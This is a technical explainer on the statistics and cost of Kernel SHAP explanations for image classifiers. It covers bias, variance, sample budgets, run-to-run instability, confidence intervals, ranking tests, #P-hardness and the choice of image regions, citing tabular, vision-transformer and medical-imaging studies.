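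They compared Kernel SHAP with a new version that is provably unbiased. The original regression depends on two summaries of the sample. The matrix $\hat A$ records how often each pair of regions was visible together, and the vector $\hat b$ records the average score associated with each region. The true long-run frequencies, $A$, require no model runs because they follow from the kernel. For instance, each region is visible in half of the draws on average. Unbiased Kernel SHAP therefore uses the exact $A$ and estimates only $b$:

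$$\hat\phi=A^{-1}\left(\hat b-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^{\top}A^{-1}\hat b-v(N)+v(\emptyset)}{\mathbf 1^{\top}A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, and the fraction shifts the coefficients so that they have the right total.

Using exact frequencies makes individual estimates worse. With the sample {ears}, {face} and {ears, face}, the unbiased version returns 5.33 for the ears, 7.33 for the face and −4.67 for the background. The original regression accounts through $\hat A$ for the fact that the background was never visible in this sample. The unbiased version assumes the usual frequency of one half, so having no recorded score for the background pulls its estimate far down. Other samples produce errors in the opposite direction, and only the average over many samples is correct.

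Covert and Lee measured both versions on 100 predictions from each of three datasets, with 100 runs per prediction and 256 sampled coalitions per run.

| Dataset | Original: squared bias | Original: variance | Unbiased: squared bias | Unbiased: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.0000 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 | 0.0208 |
| Bank marketing | 0.0000 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.0125 |
| German credit | 0.0000 | 0.0002 | 0.0026 | 0.2561 |

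The unbiased version appears to have the larger bias only because averaging 100 runs leaves some noise. It needed 24 to 36 times as many samples as the original to reach the same error on three datasets (these two and one on breast cancer), and almost 1,300 times as many on the German credit dataset.

These comparisons use tabular data with far fewer columns than an image has patches, so they don't establish that bias is negligible for images. With 196 patches, 256 coalitions would barely be enough to determine the coefficients.

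Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, help explain the difference. In their analysis, the error of the original regression depends on the misfits, the part of the scores that no additive formula can match. The error of the unbiased version depends on the scores as a whole, so it remains even when there are no interactions. They also found that the unbiased version improves if the program first subtracts from each score the value predicted by splitting the total equally among the regions. In the cat example, this correction reduces the unbiased version's variance from about 20 times that of the original to about 3 times.

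### Halving the error takes four times the budget

Covert and Lee found that the variance times the number of samples $m$ stayed roughly constant as $m$ grew, so the variance falls roughly as $1/m$. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so halving the error takes four times as many samples, and reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. In the cat example, the typical error per region is about 0.12 with 100 independent draws and 0.06 with 400.

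They could prove this rate only for the unbiased version. Mayer and Wüthrich later proved that, for large $m$, the original version's estimates are approximately normally distributed around the exact values, with a variance that shrinks as $1/m$. They also gave a formula for this variance, which depends on the squared misfits and can be estimated from the sample.

They tested the formula on a four-player game, with 1,000 repetitions at each sample size, and it was already accurate with 256 draws. But this game has only 14 partial coalitions, so 256 draws cover nearly all of them many times. Scoring each coalition once and storing the results would have given the exact answer in 16 runs, including the empty and full coalitions. With 196 patches, even a million draws cover almost none of the possible coalitions, and the test doesn't show how many draws the formula needs to become accurate there.

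### What the shap library does by default

Most people use Kernel SHAP through Lundberg's software library, shap, whose implementation differs from the textbook version in several ways. Its automatic setting budgets $2n+2{,}048$ coalitions, or 2,440 for an image with 196 patches.

The library also draws only some coalitions at random. According to *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023), it first takes all the coalitions that show or hide a single region, then those that show or hide two, and so on. It switches to random sampling when the next group is too large for the remaining budget or has too little weight to justify covering it completely.

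Their example has 15 features and a budget of 1,200 runs. The library evaluates all 30 coalitions in the first group and all 210 in the second, then draws the remaining 960 at random from the larger groups. The third group's 910 coalitions would have fitted within the budget, but they carry only about a quarter of the remaining weight, and evaluating them all would have left 50 runs for the other groups.

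Covering the first group means that the coalitions with the highest individual weights are always included, and it guarantees that the regression has a unique solution. For 196 patches, this group contains 392 coalitions, which leaves room for 2,048 more in the automatic budget. The second group contains 38,220, so the library has to sample the remaining coalitions at random.

Kelodjou and colleagues point out that a budget covering only complete groups, such as 30 or 240 in their example, gives the same result on every run. The variance is zero, but the estimate can still be biased because the program never evaluates the other coalitions. Repeating the calculation won't reveal this bias.

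Another setting is L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so sets many of them to zero. The library uses it to select regions, then fits the regression to those alone. Recent versions keep ten regions by default, so on an image with 196 patches, at least 186 would score zero, whether or not the classifier uses them.

With a small budget this may reduce the error, since it removes many noisy coefficients. But it adds a bias that a larger budget doesn't remove. If the setting keeps only the ears and face in the cat example, the fit returns 3, 5 and 0 even when it uses all eight coalitions, while the exact values are 2.83, 4.83 and 0.33. Anyone who wants estimates that approach the exact values should therefore turn this setting off, as Chen and colleagues did when they tested the library.

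### How many samples an image needs

Covert and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP needed more than 100,000 samples to converge for a vision transformer with 196 patches. They tested it on 100 random photographs from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each coalition took one model run because they used the copy of the classifier that they had trained with masking.

Computing exact Shapley values was infeasible, so the researchers ran Kernel SHAP until the estimated standard deviation for the most uncertain patch was below a tenth of the gap between the largest and smallest Shapley values. They then compared shorter runs with this reference by measuring the distance between the two sets of values, the correlation between the values, and the correlation between their ranks.

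The comparison also included an explainer network, which estimates the values for all patches in a single pass. Its estimates had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the reference for the target class and nearly 0.7 on average for the other classes. Kernel SHAP took about 120,000 model runs to become as accurate as this network, or about 40,000 when each coalition was paired with its complement. Even with pairing, Kernel SHAP took 300,000 to 1,200,000 runs per image, or 30 minutes to 2 hours, to reach the reference.

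So 100,000 runs is closer to a minimum than to a sufficient number. At 120,000 runs without pairing, the estimates were only as good as those of a visibly imperfect network. The remaining error also affected how well the maps identified important patches. In the deletion test, the fully converged values gave a lower area than the network did (0.589 versus 0.691), although the interval around 0.589 was wide.

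Reaching the reference took between 120 and 490 times as many runs as the library's automatic budget of 2,440. If the $1/m$ rule held over this whole range, the standard deviation for the most uncertain patch would be roughly one to two times the gap between the highest and lowest Shapley values. This extrapolation is rough, because the library's complete first group may reduce the error, while the instability of small samples increases it. Still, it suggests that a patch-level map made with the automatic budget could be mostly noise.

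The number of samples needed depends on the model as well as the number of regions. Covert and colleagues studied one type of network, and a classifier with weaker interactions between patches should need fewer samples. Chen and colleagues tested their regression estimators on images using decision-tree models, whose exact Shapley values are available for comparison. With 100,000 samples, the ranking of regions was perfect for MNIST digits divided into 64 regions. For CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 regions, the ranking improved markedly with more samples. Decision trees that treat pixels as columns in a table are quite different from a vision transformer, so these tests can't replace a check on neural networks.

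### Guarantees for a limited budget

A finite-sample guarantee bounds an estimate's error after a given number of draws, say 5,000, which a rule about large samples does not. Musco and Witter (2025), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, noted that Kernel SHAP had no strong guarantee of this kind, although it worked well in practice.

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) made the same observation in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. They proved that if one first shuffles each column of the data separately, a feature whose Kernel SHAP values are small on average has little effect on the model's predictions and can be dropped. This avoids the problem because it holds whether or not the estimates are close to the exact Shapley values, but for the same reason it doesn't guarantee that an individual heat map is accurate.

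Chen and colleagues then proved what appears to be the first guarantee for Kernel SHAP's accuracy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest acceptable distance between the estimated and exact values, taken over all regions together, and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. In slightly simplified form, a sufficient number of samples is

$$m=O\!\left(n\log n\left[\frac{R}{\delta\,\varepsilon^{2}}+\log\frac{n}{\delta}\right]\right)$$

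$R$ is the sum of the squared misfits over all partial coalitions, weighted by the kernel, and $O$ means the formula leaves out a constant factor. The first term in the brackets reflects how many sampled coalitions are needed to average out the misfits. It disappears if there are no interactions and otherwise quadruples when $\varepsilon$ is halved. The second term reflects how many are needed to make the sample varied enough for a stable solution.

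The guarantee mainly helps explain how the error grows with the number of regions. Users can't use it to certify a particular explanation, because calculating $R$ would require the scores of all coalitions, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that users can't evaluate their bounds. The guarantee also limits only the combined error, so it doesn't ensure that the most important patch is ranked first, and it doesn't cover the library's L1 selection.

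*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that the simple $1/m$ formula describes the error well once the sample size is of order $n\log^4 n$, if the scores are bounded and the variance has its usual size. For 196 patches this is about 150,000, ignoring the unknown constant. Because this condition is only sufficient, the formula may be accurate with far fewer samples, but the result doesn't support relying on it at a budget of 2,440.

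*Adalina* (2026) gives a bound with explicit constants for unbiased Kernel SHAP. If no score is larger than $C$ in absolute size, the following number of model runs is enough:

$$\frac{8C^{2}\,n\log n}{\varepsilon^{2}}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For probabilities, $C$ is 1. With 196 patches, a combined error of at most 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about three million runs. Even then, the typical error per patch could be 0.007, while the average Shapley value of a patch is at most about 0.005. The bound holds for every game with scores in this range, including games far more irregular than those from real photographs. Actual errors will therefore often be much smaller, but a user can't tell from the bound how much smaller they are for a given image.

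## How much explanations change from run to run

Kernel SHAP samples coalitions at random, so two runs on the same image and classifier usually give different scores. Small differences may not matter to someone who looks only at the overall pattern of a heat map, but they can reorder regions with similar scores and so change which few appear to count most.

### Rerunning the same explanation

In 2023, Kelodjou and colleagues explained inputs from a table of dried-bean measurements 20 times each, with a budget of 200 and four features per explanation. They measured agreement with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of features that appeared in all 20 explanations divided by the number that appeared in at least one. It is 1 when all runs agree, and they obtained 0.74. This is presumably an average over several inputs, because a single input with four features per explanation can only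 give 1 or a value of at most 0.6.

Hwang and colleagues did a larger study, also on tabular data, and called the disagreement "explanation multiplicity". They used four datasets on credit, income and diabetes, and five types of model, ranging from decision trees to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. They either kept the trained model and changed the explanation's random seed, or retrained the model and kept the explanation's seed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets and less on the two large ones, but the disagreement after retraining may reflect real differences between the models.

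With the model fixed, they explained each input five times and compared all ten pairs of runs. Each run filled in hidden features from 100 rows of training data, which they chose either at random or with CTE ("compress then explain"), a method that looks for rows representative of the whole dataset. These are the results for Kernel SHAP on FT-Transformer:

| Dataset | Features | Top feature differs, random rows | Top feature differs, CTE | Top three differ, random rows |
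|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 4.4% | 4.9% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 5.9% | 7.3% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 42.9% | 32.0% | 49% |

On Give Me Some Credit with random rows, the top feature changed at least once across the five runs for about two thirds of the 9,000 test cases. Feature rankings can also vary when the model is confident. The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet no feature reached the top three in more than three of the five runs, and credit history ranked anywhere from third to eleventh. This applicant was an extreme case; for the median applicant, three features reached the top three in at least four runs.

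The usual straight-line distance between two sets of scores barely reflects these changes in order. If two features score 0.050 and 0.049 in one run and swap scores in the next, their order changes but the distance is only 0.0014. Hwang and colleagues used the typical distance between two randomly generated explanations as a threshold, and the share of pairs that exceeded it rounded to 0%. The threshold was also lenient. For ten features, their formula gives about 0.125, nearly a third of the 0.4 total attribution they assumed.

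### Random coalitions and random background data

Runs can disagree because they sample different coalitions or because they use different background data, meaning the rows or images that supply values for hidden features. Give Me Some Credit has ten features and therefore only 1,024 coalitions, and each run evaluated all of them. Each run therefore returned exact Shapley values for its own background data, and the runs disagreed because each used a different 100 rows. Increasing the background data to 1,600 random rows reduced the share of comparisons in which the top three features differed from 49% to 19%.

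Each run evaluated at most 1,024 of German Credit's 65,536 coalitions. Even when every run used the whole training set as background data, the top three features differed in about 9–13% of comparisons for the two neural networks. The model and background data were the same each time, so the remaining variation must come from which coalitions each run evaluated.

For images, the sources of variation between runs depend on the baseline. If removed pixels are replaced with grey or blur, or handled by a classifier trained on masked images, only the sampled coalitions vary. If they are filled in from randomly chosen photographs, the photographs vary too, and increasing only the number of coalitions may reduce the smaller source of variation.

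An image with 196 patches also has far more regions than these tables have columns. Hwang and colleagues' test closest to that size used a table of heart measurements with 278 features, a budget of 1,024 and the shap library's option to keep ten features. The top feature differed in 34–38% of comparisons, and the top three differed in 78–84%. This test did not separate the two sources of variation.

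### Evidence from images

There is less direct evidence on images. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) reran explanations of a ResNet-50 on scanned documents, keeping the network, the image and its regions fixed. They used LIME, which also hides random regions and fits a regression to the network's scores, but with weights that don't produce Shapley values.

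The average rank correlation between LIME runs was 0.432 with superpixels from the Quickshift algorithm, 0.792 with superpixels from the SLIC algorithm, and 0.975 with a four-by-four grid. When boxes around the text were combined with a grid, the correlation fell from 0.843 for a four-by-four grid to 0.615 for a 30-by-10 grid. Finer divisions probably make Kernel SHAP less stable too, because it has to estimate more coefficients from the same number of model evaluations. The LIME correlations don't carry over to Kernel SHAP, though, since the two methods weight coalitions differently.

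Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) included small colour photographs among the datasets in *RoSHAP* and found noticeable variation between patch maps. However, they refitted the model on resampled training data before each explanation, so this variation doesn't show how much repeated explanations of one fixed classifier would differ.

### Deciding when to stop sampling

A user can estimate how much results vary between runs without repeating the whole calculation. Covert and Lee suggest computing separate estimates from small groups of coalitions during the main run. Suppose a run has evaluated 20,000 coalitions in 20 groups of 1,000, and the estimates for the most uncertain patch have a standard deviation of 0.04 across the groups. Variance is inversely proportional to sample size, so the standard deviation for the full sample is about $0.04/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.009.

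Their rule is to stop when the largest standard deviation is a small enough fraction $t$ of the gap between the highest and lowest scores:

$$\max_i\hat\sigma_i<t\,\bigl(\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i\bigr)$$

If the gap in this run is 0.3, the current ratio is 0.03, which is three times the example threshold of $t=0.01$. The run will therefore need about nine times as many coalitions, or 180,000 in total. In tests on tabular data, such forecasts were too high at first and became more accurate as the sample grew.

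The choice of $t$ matters more with many patches. If all 196 scores were pure noise with equal standard deviations, the gap between the highest and lowest would typically be about 5.5 standard deviations. The ratio would be about 0.18, so a map with no information could pass a threshold of 0.2. The threshold of 0.1 that Covert and colleagues used for their vision transformer reference avoids this, though not by a wide margin.

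Even a strict threshold doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking. Neighbouring patches in the ranking differ on average by 1/195 of the gap between the highest and lowest values, so at $t=0.01$ the most uncertain patch can still have a standard deviation about twice that difference.

### Confidence intervals

Because Kernel SHAP's estimates are approximately normal in large samples, a user can calculate confidence intervals from a single run with Mayer and Wüthrich's variance formula. For $m$ independently drawn coalitions, the estimated covariance matrix is

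$$\frac{1}{m}\,\hat J^{-1}\hat I\,\hat J^{-1}$$

The matrix $\hat J$ summarises which regions were visible together in the sampled coalitions, and $\hat I$ is the same summary with each coalition weighted by its squared misfit. Computing them requires no further model runs. Each region's standard error is the square root of its diagonal entry in the estimated covariance matrix, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

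The formula can badly understate the error when the sample is barely large enough to determine the coefficients. Suppose the program draws only {ears} and {face} in the cat example. The regression gives 2 for the ears, 4 for the face and 2 for the background. These values fit both scores exactly, so the estimated standard errors are zero, even though the exact value for the background is 0.33. The same thing happens for an image with 196 patches when 195 coalitions just determine the coefficients, and somewhat larger samples will probably still give intervals that are too narrow. The formula also assumes independent draws, so it doesn't directly apply to the shap library's default sampling, which includes some coalitions automatically.

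*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced an earlier method, BayesSHAP. The user chooses a confidence level and an interval width, and the program estimates from a small initial sample how many more coalitions it needs. Slack and colleagues tested their framework, which also covers LIME, on ImageNet photographs, MNIST digits and tabular data, and report that these estimates were accurate. BayesSHAP treats the misfits as random noise, but for a fixed image they come from interactions and may be systematically larger for some kinds of coalition. Mayer and Wüthrich's formula allows for this difference.

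Each 95% interval applies to only one region, so across 196 patches, about ten intervals on average would miss the exact Shapley value even if the method worked perfectly.

### Can two patches be ranked?

Suppose one patch scores 0.11 and another 0.09, each with a standard error of 0.015. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.015^2+0.015^2}\approx0.021$$

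The difference of 0.02 is 0.94 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.06, so the data don't show which patch matters more. If the exact difference is 0.02, about one run in six will rank the patches in the wrong order.

Kernel SHAP estimates the scores of all patches from the same coalitions, so their errors may be correlated, and a careful user would take the correlation from the covariance matrix. This difference would be significant only if the correlation were at least 0.77. That seems unlikely for a typical pair of patches, because the scores have a fixed total and an error that raises one must lower others.

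*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) extends this kind of comparison to whole rankings. Its procedure tests whether the top feature really scores higher than every feature below it, then repeats the test for the second feature and so on, stopping at the first failure. The tests account for the possibility that a feature reached the top partly by luck. A related procedure checks whether the top $K$ features are the right set, regardless of their order.

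If the ranking fails, the obvious response is to add samples until it passes. But each new test is another chance for a false success, so the real error rate ends up higher than the stated one. Goldwasser and Hooker's StableSHAP avoids this by discarding the samples for the two features it couldn't separate and drawing new ones. The new sample size for each feature is

$$m'=\left(\frac{1.96}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(s_i^2+s_j^2)$$

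where $s_i^2$ and $s_j^2$ are the variances of a single sampled marginal contribution for each feature. For the two patches above, this is 4.3 times the original sample. Even then, the chance of a significant result is only about one half if the exact difference is 0.02, because the new estimate may well come out smaller.

StableSHAP needs separate samples for each feature, so it doesn't use Kernel SHAP. With Kernel SHAP, discarding the data for one pair of features would mean discarding all the data. For Kernel SHAP, Goldwasser and Hooker offer SPRT-SHAP, which keeps all samples and applies a stricter test that remains valid however often the program checks.

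Their guarantees assume that the estimates are independent, unbiased and normally distributed with known variances, which is only approximately true. In tests on neural networks for five tabular datasets, the error rates stayed within the chosen limits when the methods gave a result, but often they gave none. For more than a quarter of inputs in the German Credit dataset, checking existing explanations at the 5% level failed to confirm even the top feature. SPRT-SHAP usually couldn't confirm the order of the top five features for every input within its sample limit. These datasets had only 12 to 30 features, so ranking 196 image patches is likely to be harder.

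### Stable but wrong

An estimator that gave every patch the same score would produce the same explanation on every run, but the user would learn nothing about the image from it. Less obvious versions of this problem arise when people try to make Kernel SHAP more stable.

Kelodjou and colleagues' remedy, ST-SHAP, changes how the shap library samples groups of coalitions, which they call layers. ST-SHAP completes each layer before starting the next and samples at random only in the last one. In their example with 15 features, it draws 50 coalitions at random, compared with the library's 960. If the budget ends exactly at a complete layer, ST-SHAP does no random sampling.

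However, ST-SHAP ignores the remaining layers, which can make its values inaccurate. Suppose a cat picture has four patches, two of which each contain an eye. The classifier gives a score of 1 if any three patches or just the two eye patches are visible, and 0 otherwise. The exact Shapley values are 1/3 for each eye patch and 1/6 for each of the others. The first layer contains only single patches, which all score 0, and sets of three, which all score 1. ST-SHAP restricted to this layer therefore gives every patch 1/4 on every run, even though the eye patches matter more.

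Kelodjou and colleagues compared the first-layer scores with exact SHAP values for three kinds of model on five tabular datasets. They measured agreement with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a result no better than giving every feature the same score. The average $R^2$ was above 0.9 in eight of the 15 cases, but 0.02 for a random forest on credit-card data and −0.07 for a support vector machine on the bean data. They regard the first-layer scores as a separate attribution method. The scores satisfy efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but they must violate the dummy axiom because they differ from Shapley values.

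Stabilising the background data can cause a similar problem. Hwang and colleagues also tried K-Means, which replaces the training data with 100 representative points, and the runs then agreed closely. But this replacement also changes the game for which Shapley values are computed. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training set in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% when 100 random rows were used instead. Repeated runs, narrow confidence intervals and a successful ranking test would not reveal this error, because they all depend on the same chosen background data.

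## Why high resolution makes the calculation expensive

If each pixel is a region, even a 10 by 10 pixel image has $2^{100}$ coalitions, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$. A computer that evaluated one coalition per nanosecond would take about $4\times10^{13}$ years to evaluate them all, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Many image classifiers use 224 by 224 pixel images, which have 50,176 regions, so the number of coalitions has 15,105 digits.

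Estimators don't try every coalition, but they still need many model runs when they treat each pixel separately. Revealing the pixels one at a time in a single random order takes 50,176 runs and gives one marginal contribution per pixel. At 1,000 images a second, one order takes 50 seconds and 1,000 orders take 14 hours. With 196 patches instead of pixels, 1,000 orders take just over three minutes.

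Kernel SHAP does not require complete orderings, but it needs at least 50,175 coalitions to determine a coefficient for every pixel. Its regression also uses a square matrix with one row and one column per region. The matrix sizes below assume double precision, which takes 8 bytes per number.

| Regions | Coalitions | Model runs for one order | Regression matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,176 pixels | $3\times10^{15104}$ | 50,176 | 20 GB |
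| 196 patches | $10^{59}$ | 196 | 0.3 MB |
| 49 squares | $6\times10^{14}$ | 49 | 0.02 MB |

Some graphics cards can hold a 20 GB matrix, so memory alone doesn't make the calculation impossible. But doubling the image's width and height makes the matrix 16 times as large, and solving the equations takes about 64 times as long.

### The number of runs and the cost of each run

Running the classifier takes most of the computing time, so the total time is roughly the number of runs multiplied by the time per run. The number of runs depends on the number of image regions, how strongly they interact and how accurate the result should be. The time per run depends on the network and the size of its input image. Grouping pixels into patches therefore reduces the number of runs, but each run usually still processes a full-size image.

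Kernel SHAP needed at least 100,000 runs for a vision transformer. These take 100 seconds at 1,000 images a second, but nearly three hours on a network that handles only ten images a second. Averaging over 50 fillings for each coalition multiplies either time by 50.

Higher resolution can increase both the number of regions and the work per model run. An image of 448 by 448 pixels contains 784 patches of the usual 16 by 16 pixels, compared with 196 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and a typical convolutional network does about four times as much work per run. Keeping 196 patches and making each one larger avoids the extra regions but not the extra work per run.

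### Why a single pixel carries little signal

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, point out that the information in an image generally lies in relationships between many pixels, so changing one pixel is unlikely to affect the prediction much. If the scores are probabilities, the average Shapley value is at most 0.005 when the image is divided into 196 patches, but at most 0.00002 when it is divided into 50,176 pixels. A network that returns its probabilities as 16-bit numbers can't reliably represent such a small change, because 16-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart.

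The average pixel score is 1/256 of the average patch score, but each coefficient's sampling error stays roughly the same if the regression's misfits stay about as large. Matching the relative precision of the patch scores would then take about $256^2$, or 65,536, times as many coalitions. If the patch scores took 100,000 runs, the pixel scores would take 6.6 billion, or 76 days at 1,000 images a second. This estimate is rough because scattered missing pixels may produce quite different misfits from missing patches.

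### What #P-hardness rules out

Probably no fast algorithm can compute exact Shapley values for all networks, even if it avoids evaluating every coalition. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The problem is #P-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would provide fast algorithms for all of #P, a class of counting problems such as finding how many combinations of true and false satisfy a logical formula. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any #P-hard problem.

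*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) shows that the difficulty of computing Shapley values depends on both the type of model and the assumed distribution of the data. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves that the calculation is hard even for binarised neural networks, a heavily simplified type, with only one hidden layer. The proof turns a logical formula into such a network, with one input per variable, so that computing the Shapley values is as hard as counting the inputs that make the formula true. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) shows that the calculation is intractable for several kinds of neural network even with a simple fixed baseline, and also with the marginal and conditional value functions.

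These results concern the hardest cases, so they don't rule out computing exact Shapley values quickly for a particular network and image. They also don't rule out sampling, which can keep the error below a fixed amount with high probability when the scores are bounded.

Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, calculated exact Shapley values for a small convolutional network and a handwritten digit divided into an 8 by 8 grid. The grid gives $2^{64}$ coalitions, more than $10^{19}$, but the calculation took 34 seconds. Their program handles a family of coalitions together, such as those that include one region and exclude another, and calculates upper and lower limits on the network's output that hold for every member. If the two limits are equal, the program needs no further work on that family. Otherwise, it splits the family according to whether another region is visible.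 In the cat example, the score is 8 whenever the ears and face are both visible, so the program could treat the two coalitions that contain them, with and without the background, as one family.

The digit was a favourable case. The program finished quickly because the score was the same for many coalitions, probably in part because hiding a black square behind a black baseline changes nothing. On tabular data, the program found exact values for up to $2^{25}$ coalitions, while the shap library's exact method ran out of memory above $2^{20}$. But for three datasets with fewer than 60 columns, the program couldn't even find tight limits. A photograph with 196 patches and a large network is much further beyond what it can handle.

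### Fewer, larger regions

The usual remedy is to divide the image into tens or hundreds of regions, such as grid squares, superpixels or a vision transformer's patches. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) uses whole objects as regions, which an object detector finds and a segmentation model outlines. This makes the explanation easy to read, but an object the detector misses gets no score of its own.

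Even a few hundred regions can require a lot of computing time. For a test on 100 photographs, *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* used about 250 superpixels and 5,000 samples per image, a tenth of the samples used for the brown bear. At about an hour per thousand samples, the rate for the bear image, the whole test would take about 500 hours.

A division of the image made in advance may also miss the relevant area. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) object in *ShapBPT* that methods using such a division can't refine it afterwards. Recursive methods, such as the one in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022), divide the promising areas further as they go.

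The regions can also lie inside the network. A convolutional network turns the picture into successively smaller grids of numbers, called feature maps. *Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats each position in the last convolutional layer as a region. In VGG-16, an older image classifier, this layer has 14 by 14 positions, which again gives 196 regions. The program hides a position by replacing its values with the average of the feature map, then reruns only the later layers. It samples 10,000 orders by default, which takes about two million of these partial runs, and then enlarges the resulting map to the size of the picture.

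Zheng and colleagues tested the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by keeping mainly the highlighted areas visible. The class probability fell by 28.0% on average, compared with 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM, two methods that also use feature maps. For VGG-16, the share of the map inside the object's bounding box was similar across the four methods compared, at 39.95% to 40.45%.

However, the scores belong to positions in the feature map, and each position in VGG-16's last convolutional layer can depend on an area of up to 196 by 196 pixels. The enlarged map shows each score on a small patch of the image, even though the score may depend on pixels well outside that patch.

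### Object detectors and medical images

An object detector returns boxes with class labels, so the value function has to track one chosen detection. In *BSED*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2023) score each masked image by its best match with that detection, multiplying the overlap between the two boxes by the class score. They resize images to about 600 pixels and hide squares of 32 by 32 pixels.

To save runs, BSED uses four coalition sizes, with 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the picture visible. For each size, it compares the average score when a square is visible with the average when it is hidden. With 6,000 masks per size, explaining one car took 174 seconds on one graphics card. D-RISE, a simpler method that uses only one mask density, took 47 seconds.

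The four coalition sizes give only a crude approximation. On COCO photographs, the sum of the attributions differed from the detection score, which can't exceed 1, by 0.184 on average. With a single coalition size, the gap was 0.511. Using more than four sizes would probably reduce the gap further, because the score may change quickly when the picture is almost empty or almost complete.

Medical scans can be far larger. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Brioso, Sichili and colleagues, 2026) explains a network that marks lymph nodes and the spleen in CT scans. An average scan had 237 by 512 by 512 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), or 62 million. The method analyses only the surroundings of a chosen area and reuses earlier results for any block of the scan that a coalition leaves unchanged. Each coalition still took about four seconds, so 100,000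 would take more than four days.

With several hundred regions, the study used only 2,000 coalitions, which took two to two and a half hours per scan. With whole organs as regions, it used 1,000 coalitions and took about an hour. But the analysed area contained only about nine organs, and nine regions have just 512 coalitions, so evaluating each coalition once would have given exact values in roughly half the time.

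Digital microscope slides used in pathology can exceed a billion pixels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) says that SHAP requires too much computation to be practical at the level of pixels and recommends using cells, glands or tissue regions instead. Dividing a billion-pixel slide into patches of 16 by 16 pixels would still leave about four million regions. Reducing that number to 196 would require patches more than 2,000 pixels wide, which is far too coarse to pick out a single cell.

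Size also makes such maps harder to evaluate. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which compares explanation methods on whole slides, checks whether a map scores the tumour above its immediate surroundings. If the comparison included the entire slide, distant background would dominate the result.

### Merging regions changes the question

A coarse map can differ from a blurred version of a fine one. Suppose we merge the face and background in the cat example. The ears alone are worth 2, the merged region alone is worth 4, and both together are worth 8. The ears add 2 if they come first and 4 if they come second, so their Shapley value rises from 2.83 to 3. The merged region gets 5, while the separate values of the face and background add up to 5.17.

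The difference comes from the interaction of all three regions, which is worth 1. The ears received a third of it before the merge, and they receive half now that there are only two regions. In general, merging regions affects another region's value only through interactions that involve that region and at least two of the merged ones. These are probably common in photographs, where an ear, an eye and a nose may count for more together than separately.

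Adding up pixel scores within each patch therefore doesn't generally give the patch's Shapley value, as *groupShapley* (2021) points out for groups of features. It would also require computing the pixel scores first, which grouping is meant to avoid.

### How much the choice of regions matters in practice

Pihlgren and Främling compared superpixels with a square grid on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, dividing each into either a 7 by 7 grid or about 49 superpixels. Superpixels outperformed the grid by 2.9 percentage points. Testing more than 300 combinations of settings took close to a billion model runs.

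Using more masks also helped, up to a point. With randomly drawn masks, the SHAP formula scored 6.8% on symmetric relevance gain with 50 masks, 22.3% with 400, and 24.0% with either 4,000 or 8,000, depending on the network. Going beyond 400 masks therefore improved the score less than using superpixels did on average. The score depends only on the order in which pixels are hidden, so it doesn't show that 400 masks give accurate Shapley values. The regression described in the paper also appears to apply the kernel before squaring the errors, which would square the weights and produce something other than Shapley values.

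Superpixels suit photographs, but they can cause an explanation to miss important parts of a document. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 scanned documents from a dataset in which many pages carry an identification code that reveals the class. When LIME used boxes around the text as regions, it ranked the code first in 15 documents. When it used superpixels, it ranked the code among the top five regions in only five of those 15. In the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39.

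Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to superpixels that merge the small code with the surrounding background. Sampling noise may have contributed, since LIME's rankings also varied more between runs with superpixels than with text boxes. Kernel SHAP may not produce the same ranks, but it also can't separate the code from its background if both belong to the same region.

Brioso and colleagues compared three kinds of region on eight CT scans: whole organs, regular blocks, and blocks split along organ boundaries. They used a normalised measure that works like symmetric relevance gain, with higher scores being better. One value function measured overlap with the network's original marking, and another penalised tissue that the network marked only after parts of the scan were hidden.

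| Regions | Overlap with original marking | Newly marked tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Whole organs | 0.59 | 0.53 |
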